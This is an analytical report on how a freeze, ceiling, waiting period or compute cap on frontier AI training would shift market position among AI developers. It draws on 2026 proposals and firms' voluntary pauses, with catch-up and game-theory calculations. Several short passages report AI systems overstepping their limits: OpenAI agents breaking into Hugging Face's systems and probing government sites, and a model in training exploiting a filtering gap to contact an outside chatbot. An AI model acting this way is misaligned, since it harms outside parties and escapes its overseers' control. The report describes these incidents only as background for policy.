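# How a freeze on frontier AI training would shift market position among AI firms

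## What a training freeze is and who competes at the frontier

A training freeze is a binding stop or cap on training more capable AI models, set by law or by agreement between firms. Firms can still sell their existing models. No such rule is in force in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. But in 2026 two members of Congress proposed one, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each temporarily held back some training.

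Most people who want a freeze fear that developers will lose control of their AI systems, but a freeze would also change who makes money from AI. It might prevent rivals from overtaking a firm that already has a strong model on the market, or it might force that firm to stop improving its model while they catch up. The outcome depends largely on which stages of development the rule stops.

### Making and selling a frontier model

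A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. Developers start by pretraining a neural network, which has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The network predicts the next fragment of text, or token, across trillions of tokens of writing and code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. A pretraining run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use.

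After pretraining, developers tune the model to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers and rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing in this stage goes into generating the attempts. A firm can halt reinforcement learning while continuing pretraining, or the reverse.

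The firm then runs the finished model for customers, who pay by subscription or by the token. Its own researchers use the model too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of the company's new code (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A new model therefore earns money and also speeds up work on its successor. Some of the proposals below target only the second use.

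Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at roughly 6 × N × D for pretraining, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running the finished model takes about 2 × N operations per token. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain and 4 × 10¹¹ per token to serve. Serving would overtake pretraining in total compute once the firm had processed 90 trillion tokens for its users, which is three times the number of training tokens. That ratio is the same for a model of any size (6ND divided by 2N is 3D). The rule leaves out tuning and failed experiments, which can take a lot of compute. A firm pretrains a model once, but the compute needed to serve it grows with use. Broadly the same chips can do both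 jobs.

### Incumbents, challengers and rent

In this report, an incumbent is a firm that already has a frontier model, users and large computing capacity when a freeze begins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify at the end of 2026. Whether Meta and Elon Musk's xAI qualify depends on how close to the frontier a firm must be. A challenger is a firm still trying to reach the frontier.

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese. Developers may earn little from copies that other people run, but a free model that is nearly as good as an incumbent's limits what the incumbent can charge. A freeze could prevent the next open-weight model, but the current ones would stay in circulation because nobody can recall published weights.

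Economic rent is profit above what a firm needs to keep it in the business. If a firm would keep selling a model for a profit of $1 billion a year, but weak competition lets it make $1.5 billion, the extra $500 million is rent. A windfall is rent that a firm receives because of a rule rather than its own effort. A developer gets a windfall if it earns more because the law forbids anyone to build a better model, but not if it earns more because it built a better model itself. Under a freeze, an incumbent would probably earn more for both reasons, and it would be hard to tell how much came from each.

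Grandfathering means giving existing participants rights under a new rule free of charge. A city that caps the number of taxis and gives the permits to current drivers has grandfathered them, and the permits soon have a market value even though the drivers paid nothing for them. A freeze that leaves existing models on sale similarly gives the firms that already have frontier models the right to sell them.

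### Four measures that people call a pause

In the simplest kind of training freeze, nobody trains a more capable model until the freeze ends. The closest current example is voluntary and covers one stage of training at one firm. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027.

A common ceiling sets one limit on capability or training compute for every firm, and firms below it may still advance. If regulators set it at the level of the best existing model, the leader has to stop while the other firms can catch up. No such ceiling is in force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on November 30, 2026, when they called for evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

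Under a compulsory waiting period, by contrast, a developer may train a model but must then wait before using it for some purpose. In the version now under discussion, that purpose is research on the next model. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during the wait with the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. No government requires such a wait, but Anthropic is trying a 14-day one on itself.

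Finally, a government or a firm can halt releases while internal work continues. The clearest cases, now over, came in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, as Nolan describes. These restrictions applied to access, not training. Their financial effect on a firm is close to the reverse of a training freeze's, because sales suffer immediately while firms keep competing on capability out of public view.

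In this report, a training freeze means a binding stop or ceiling. Waiting periods are a form of pacing, which slows capability gains without stopping them. Most of the industry figures who called for a slowdown in 2026 were asking for pacing, not a freeze.

### What the 2026 proposals would require

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. None of the leading labs did. As worded, the request would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model but allowed labs that had not yet matched GPT-4 to keep going until they did.

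The 2026 wave began on July 28, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count passed 1,200 within a day or so. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the text. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it. According to the experts Nolan cites, one reason for going to the government is that a company that slows down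 alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

Amodei went further in September. In January he had still held that slowing AI was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls. By Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the position had changed, mainly because AI was speeding up its own development and because of an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The essay has a three-step plan:

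- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

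Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the essay, he also dismissed the 2023 letter, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, so the extra months from a pause would have been of little use.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published on November 30, rejects a full stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Amodei instead asks for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more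 capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. As worded, the limit would not stop the developer from selling the model in the meantime. Amodei also argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes these passages with approval.

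One part of Amodei's proposal is closer to a freeze than its label suggests, because it would let the government block internal training, as well as releases, when a model presents an unacceptable risk to the public. A firm blocked from training would have to stop while its rivals continued. That may well be the right safety policy, but it would affect competition very differently from an industry-wide stop.

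Of the proposals covered here, only the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose a freeze by statute. Their September 23 bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A form of licensing would follow, with firms required to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

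Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Read broadly, that could include models already on sale, in which case incumbents would lose current products as well as future ones. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti gives it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said the same week that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

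The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the most immediate action. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains the group's view that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international slowdown deal with China. The pause would cover more than training, since it would also stop the experiments that make later training more efficient. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, the group thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. If development is slowed rather than paused, the group prefers caps on compute for AI research to Amodei's approach of blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety improvements.

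Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore thinks an international deal is necessary. Such a deal matters for competition between firms because a purely American freeze would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

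Neither side expects short waiting periods to delay AI progress by years. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate delays of 126 and 37 days respectively, but to a later milestone, superintelligence. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress would accelerate. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

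### What the firms have actually done

OpenAI was the first to act, announcing on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its own safety framework. Some of the work had already resumed by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business daily Yicai. Altman still expected new models soon and said the delay would affect later releases.

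The September pause was broader and shorter. On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It also decided to abandon that model's training run and start over. Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI told reporters it expects to "hit pause" again.

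Anthropic delayed the earlier stage, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted the delay. Separately, after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

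Views differ on how much these steps set the firms back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests a smaller effect: because other research continued, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time tuning the result, as it would have done anyway. 刘 records similar doubts about OpenAI in August, with some observers asking whether safety might become a convenient explanation for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these suspicions are right, which is a fair reason, in addition to the pauses' short length, to treat the voluntary pauses of 2026 as weak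 evidence about what a binding freeze would do.

### Is the market already concentrated?

Revenue figures exist for two of the incumbents, OpenAI and Anthropic. 刘 reports that in the second quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, up 18% from $5.7 billion in the first, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. Anthropic therefore had about 63% of their combined revenue. It was also still growing quickly. By the end of July its annualised revenue (the current rate of sales carried forward for a year) had passed $65 billion, or over $16 billion a quarter.

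These shares do not cover the whole market, because Google and Meta sell or give away AI inside much larger businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic may also record sales through cloud partners differently. Shares of use are even harder to establish. A free chat user brings in almost nothing, a company running coding agents all day brings in a lot, and nobody measures the use of open-weight models on private servers. Revenue probably overstates Anthropic's share of users and understates OpenAI's.

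Those who see the market as concentrated can point to the small number of competing firms. When organisers gathered signatures from across the frontier AI industry in July, nearly all came from four companies. A new firm must spend a huge amount on chips before its first sale, and safety work is adding to that expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, which a firm with large revenues can afford more easily than a newcomer.

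Anthropic's rise gives some support to the view that the market is open to new firms. It launched in 2021, years after OpenAI and Google had begun, and now outsells OpenAI by a wide margin. Leads are also short, with Chinese models rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, according to Amodei. But Anthropic entered when a competitive training run was far cheaper, so its rise may be a poor guide to the prospects of a firm founded today. Its founders had also built models at OpenAI, experience that few newcomers have.

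Both descriptions seem to fit, since there are few sellers and their order is unstable. The instability probably matters more for a freeze, because firms in this market have overtaken one another mostly by releasing better models. A market with only a handful of firms can still be fiercely competitive as long as each of them can do that, and a freeze would take away this way of competing.

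## When a freeze preserves incumbents' lead and when it lets rivals catch up

A freeze protects the leading firm only if it restricts rivals at least as much as it restricts the leader. The test for each design is how its rules would change the gap that exists between an incumbent and a rival when the freeze starts.

That requires a unit of capability, such as a point on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that two models can be compared even if nobody has run them on the same tests. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6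 points a year, according to company figures quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the Mythos*. At that rate, a 7-point lead equals about six months of progress.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so a gap of 7 points near the top of the scale may mean more or less than the same gap lower down. The calculations below are precise enough to distinguish six months from two years, but not six months from seven months.

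### How far behind the rivals are

The incumbents' models score close together on Epoch's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Open-weight developers are further behind, though the gap depends on the test. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese firm Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyberattack and defence skills.

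Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and made a tongue-in-cheek prediction of zero lag on a day for which Raschka later found a lag of 93 days. Dborin also found that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap with any single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models. They also think that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue.

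The best open-weight models seem to trail closed models by three to seven months. The true lag is probably longer because, as Raschka notes, the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### A stop on all training

If no firm may train a model more capable than those it already has, the gaps between firms stay as they were on the first day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index that Raschka used (a different scale from Epoch's), compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot would remain 31 points behind for as long as such a freeze lasted.

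The lag in days is a poor measure during a freeze because it would keep growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though neither its score nor the older Claude score it had matched changed in between. After a year-long freeze, Moonshot would be 15 months behind by this measure but would need no more work to catch up than before.

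A freeze is valuable to the leader because leads normally erode quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Epoch concluded that a firm with a fixed level of capability would struggle to keep a market advantage. A freeze lets the leader keep its advantage, at least against newly trained models.

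Which firm benefits from a freeze depends heavily on when it starts. A freeze in late October 2026 would have left Anthropic and OpenAI tied on Epoch's index, while one in early December would have left Anthropic ahead on Raschka's. Firms that expected a freeze would therefore have a strong reason to finish a training run before it began, and announcing the start date could cause a burst of the training it was meant to prevent.

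The ranking might also change when the freeze ends. If the rule covers only training, researchers can keep developing methods and testing them on small models, and firms can keep buying chips. The firm with the most idle hardware and methods untried at scale, probably an incumbent, would make the largest immediate gain when training resumed. The broader pause favoured by Lifland's group, which would also stop experiments, would make that immediate gain smaller.

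Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the informal slowdown of August 2026 to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers line up behind a safety car and may not overtake. The ban on overtaking fits a stop well. But cars also bunch up behind the safety car and the leader loses most of its lead, which is closer to what happens under a common ceiling.

### A common ceiling

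If the leader is waiting at the ceiling and a rival improves at a steady rate, then

time to parity = (ceiling − rival's score) ÷ rival's yearly gain.

A rival that is 7 points below the ceiling on Epoch's index and gains 14 points a year, close to the recent pace at the frontier, would reach the ceiling in six months (7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 years). At the same pace, a rival 21 points below would need a year and a half. The incumbent's own speed doesn't affect these times because the freeze stops it from rising above the ceiling.

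The rival's yearly gain is the uncertain part of this estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores that allow a rough check on two Chinese developers in 2025. DeepSeek went from 139.3 in January, with its R1 model, to 144.7 in late September, a rate of 7.7 points a year. Moonshot went from 140.4 in July to 145.1 in November, or 14.6 points a year. At those rates, a 7-point gap would close in just under six months to almost eleven. Even this range is too precise, because Epoch's uncertainty interval for each score is four to six points wide, about as large as the gains.

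The pace of progress also varies. Epoch found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A rival that adopts such a method late could close a gap much faster than its past progress suggests.

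#### If the rival was copying the frontier

A rival may make some of its progress by training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), reading the leader's papers and hiring the leader's staff. Under a ceiling, these methods help less and less as the rival gets close to the leader, because there is less left to copy.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the points a year that the rival gains from its own work. Let *c* be the points a year that it gains from copying at the start, and assume that this part shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. Then

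time to parity = (gap ÷ *c*) × ln(1 + *c* ÷ *a*).

For the rival above, with a gap of 7 points and a starting pace of 14 points a year, the results are:

- With no copying, parity takes six months.
- If half of the starting pace comes from copying, it takes a little over eight months.
- If three quarters comes from copying, it takes eleven months.
- If all of it comes from copying, the rival never quite arrives, but after a year it is only about one point short.

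A difference of one point is well within Epoch's margin of error, and few customers would notice it. Dependence on copying therefore delays catching up under a ceiling but does little to prevent it. A rival that relies entirely on copying may even gain more from a ceiling than other rivals do, because it would otherwise stay permanently behind the moving frontier. The model assumes that the rival keeps its access to the leader's products and ideas, but an incumbent stuck at a ceiling would have strong reason to restrict that access.

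#### Equal scores at unequal cost

Two firms with the same score can have very different costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

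The cost of serving a given level of capability falls fastest just after someone first reaches that level, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If a rival reaches the ceiling six months after the leader, the leader could therefore already be serving the same capability at a fraction of the original cost. Tabarrok (2026) gives this as a reason to think that open models threaten the leading firms less than they appear to, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. A ceiling on capability would also leave the leader free to work full-time on reducing costs.

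It is hard to say how large this advantage would be. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the fall in prices that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. Roodman and Bye treat their own figures as approximate. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented on their article that part of the fall may come from investors subsidising users rather than from cheaper technology. Still, the slowdown with age suggests that a leader's cost advantage would shrink under a long ceiling, because the easy savings come early.

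### A proportional slowdown

Suppose instead that every firm keeps improving, but at half its former rate. A rival 7 points behind stays 7 points behind, but it now takes a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current level, because it gains half as many points per year. Each new model from the leader also stays the best on the market for twice as long. This may be the best arrangement for an incumbent, since it keeps its lead in capability, has longer to earn money from each model and still has something new to sell.

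The pacing measures of 2026 would have a much smaller effect. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) ridicules Anthropic's 14-day wait by comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had first likened Amodei's proposals to slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h is more accurate. The complaint is about safety, but the same speeds can be used to estimate the effect on market position. Slowing from 90 to 50 would stretch a six-month lag to almost eleven months, while slowing to 85 would add about eleven days.

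A waiting period also doesn't slow all firms proportionally. Anthropic applies its wait only to models that advance the frontier, so a firm behind the frontier could adopt the same policy and never have to wait. A legal requirement on the same terms would slow only the leader and narrow the gap a little each time. The effect would be small with a 14-day wait, but it could become substantial if an agency used the power Amodei wants to give it to make the wait much longer.

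### A halt on releases

If firms may train models but not release them, the public gap between firms stays fixed while the real gap can grow unseen. Anthropic's figures from December 2026 suggest how much progress can stay hidden. Its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. That 6.9-point difference is about six months of progress at the older trend, and it arose without a freeze. Six more months at that trend with no new release would double it.

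The recent pace is faster. Anthropic's unreleased models went from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points in about three months. The series is too short to project far, but it suggests that the hidden lead could grow faster than the older trend implies.

Other incumbents would also be building hidden leads. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that beats its public ones, at least at predicting the text of OpenAI's own code, though Anthropic does not know how capable that model is. So a release halt need not change the gap between incumbents. It mainly hurts firms that learn from public models, because they can study only the models released before the halt began. When it ends, the incumbents can release a year's progress at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens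 inside AI labs, and proposes measures that would help, such as how much AI research AI does.

Unreleased models also make it harder to set a common ceiling. Suppose regulators had set one in November 2026 at 179.4, the level of the best public Claude model. Anthropic already had an internal model 6.9 points above that. If the rule had let firms use and sell every model they had already trained, Anthropic would have kept its lead permanently, because rivals could not legally have closed it. To hold every firm to the same ceiling, regulators would have had to bar Anthropic from using or selling the internal model, or set the limit at 186.3, which would have let everyone else go beyond the public frontier.

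### What should a ceiling measure?

The catch-up formula assumes that regulators can measure capability well enough to enforce a limit, which is becoming more difficult. The evaluation group METR reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly while its tests are becoming less able to measure them (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Regulators would also get scores late, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

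OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Labs would reach these milestones at different times, so one with strong safety research could move past a limit while others were still held to it.

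Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It does not measure what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss on OpenAI's curve, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

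A freeze that held an incumbent at a fixed loss would still have allowed the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, which is worth about 19 months of progress at the older trend. Rivals that reached the same loss limit would still have been far behind. Kaplan also points out that a firm could make its loss look worse while losing almost no business, since customers do not choose models by their loss.

### A cap on training compute

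Compute is easier to count, so many proposals would limit the number of operations in a training run. The effect on competition then depends on how well each firm uses the operations it is allowed:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, a firm can reach today's capability next year with one-sixth of today's operations. Now take an incumbent at the cap and a rival with one-sixth of its training compute and equally good methods. What happens over the next year depends on both firms' research:

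| Incumbent's yearly efficiency gain | Rival's yearly efficiency gain | Rival's effective compute after a year, relative to the incumbent's |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sixfold | Equal |
| Sixfold | Sixfold | One-sixth |
| Sixfold | Fourfold | One-ninth |
| Sixfold | Ninefold | One-quarter |

The rival catches up in a year if the incumbent stands still, but never does if the incumbent improves its methods equally fast. Even with a ninefold gain against the incumbent's sixfold, the rival would need about four and a half years. A compute cap therefore sets a common ceiling on capability only if the leader stops doing research, and no leader would choose to stop.

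The rival can also close the gap by buying more chips until it too reaches the cap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A challenger that expanded its training compute threefold a year would make up the sixfold difference in about 20 months. Without a cap, the incumbent would be expanding too, so the cap helps challengers that can raise the money. Once both firms reached the cap, better methods would be the only source of a lead in effective compute.

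Smaller rivals may not get the full sixfold gain. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves almost nothing in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A rival with one-sixth of the leader's compute would probably lose little from this, but a university with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute might lose a lot.

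#### Why a cap may bind less than it seems to

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and in many cases far fewer. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes tuning as well as pretraining. A cap of 10²⁶ on each run would therefore have left much of Anthropic's 2026 product line unaffected. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

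The largest models may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that Mythos and Fable may well have used more compute, and guesses around 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. If he is right, a cap of 10²⁶ would have blocked Fable 5 when Anthropic trained it. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, developers could make up that threefold difference in about seven months. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. They would also have to keep guessing the rate of efficiency gains as AI systems take over more of the research.

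Compute remains important. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing the key to AI progress, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Beyond any single training run, firms also use compute to test ideas, generate training data and run models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A cap on single runs would hold every firm to the same limit for the final training run, but incumbents would still have far more compute for working out what to put into that run.

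A cap on all compute used to improve AI would constrain firms more, but it would also be harder to define, because firms could relabel research as product development or safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that companies could not escape by reframing their work, and they recommend erring on the side of counting too much. A broad definition would help a small challenger by closing loopholes for the incumbents, but it could also catch ordinary work on the challenger's own product.

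#### Secret methods

Without a cap, a firm with worse methods can make up for them by using more compute. Under a cap, it can do this only until it reaches the limit, after which it needs better methods. Suppose two firms both train at the cap, efficiency grows sixfold a year, and the rival learns each of the leader's methods after a delay. The leader would have about 1.6 times the rival's effective compute with a delay of three months, 2.4 times with six months, and six times with a year. Secrecy, which is one advantage among several without a cap, would become the main advantage among firms training at the limit.

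Labs already guard their methods closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Labs usually keep even the amount of compute in a training run secret. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, accepted that doing so weakened Anthropic's competitive position, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, a compute cap would suit Anthropic better than most of its peers.

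Governments could remove this advantage by making firms publish their methods. backslashN describes a proposed international agreement, Plan A, that would require publication on the theory that authorities would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use the methods. Challengers would gain the most, because they could copy the leader's efficiency at once and would need only the chips. But if frontier training takes as little compute as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, developers could soon use the published methods on clusters too small to monitor.

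## What incumbents would gain and lose in costs, prices and valuation

An incumbent could lose its lead during a freeze and still become more profitable, because it would no longer have to pay to train new frontier models. The gain would depend mainly on how much it had been spending on training and how far prices fell as rivals' models became as good as its own.

### Why rivals can profit from a joint stop

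Two hypothetical AI firms have equally good models, and each earns 15 a year after all costs except training. Each spends 10 of that on training its next model and keeps 5. If both stop training, neither takes customers from the other, and each keeps the full 15. If only one trains, it gets a better model and takes 12 of the other's earnings. It then earns 27, spends 10 on training and keeps 17, while the firm that stopped keeps 3.

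| | Firm B trains | Firm B stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A trains | A keeps 5, B keeps 5 | A keeps 17, B keeps 3 |
| Firm A stops | A keeps 3, B keeps 17 | A keeps 15, B keeps 15 |

If B trains, A keeps 5 by training and 3 by stopping. If B stops, A keeps 17 by training and 15 by stopping. A keeps 2 more by training in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both train and keep 5, though both would prefer to stop and keep 15. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI labs of summer 2026. A binding freeze removes the option of training alone, so each firm ends up 10 better off.

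Since the firms face this choice every year, they might keep a truce without a law. If A broke the truce, it would gain 2 in the first year, but B would start training again and A would be 10 worse off in every later year. Breaking the truce would be profitable only if A valued profit next year at less than a sixth of the same profit this year, and few firms discount future profit that steeply.

Real labs keep racing, so the example must leave something out. Competition law may forbid a truce, and labs cannot easily see one another's training runs. Probably more important, a lab that trains while the others pause may expect to stay ahead for good, especially if its models speed up its own research, and retaliation would then come too late to matter.

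The example also assumes that training only moves customers from one firm to the other, so the two firms' combined earnings before training costs are 30 in every cell of the table. If better models also bring in new customers, the firms lose some growth under a freeze and gain less than 10 from stopping together.

### When falling prices use up the gain

Now let rivals catch up, as they could under a common ceiling, and let prices fall. For each firm,

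gain from the freeze = training cost avoided − fall in earnings before training costs.

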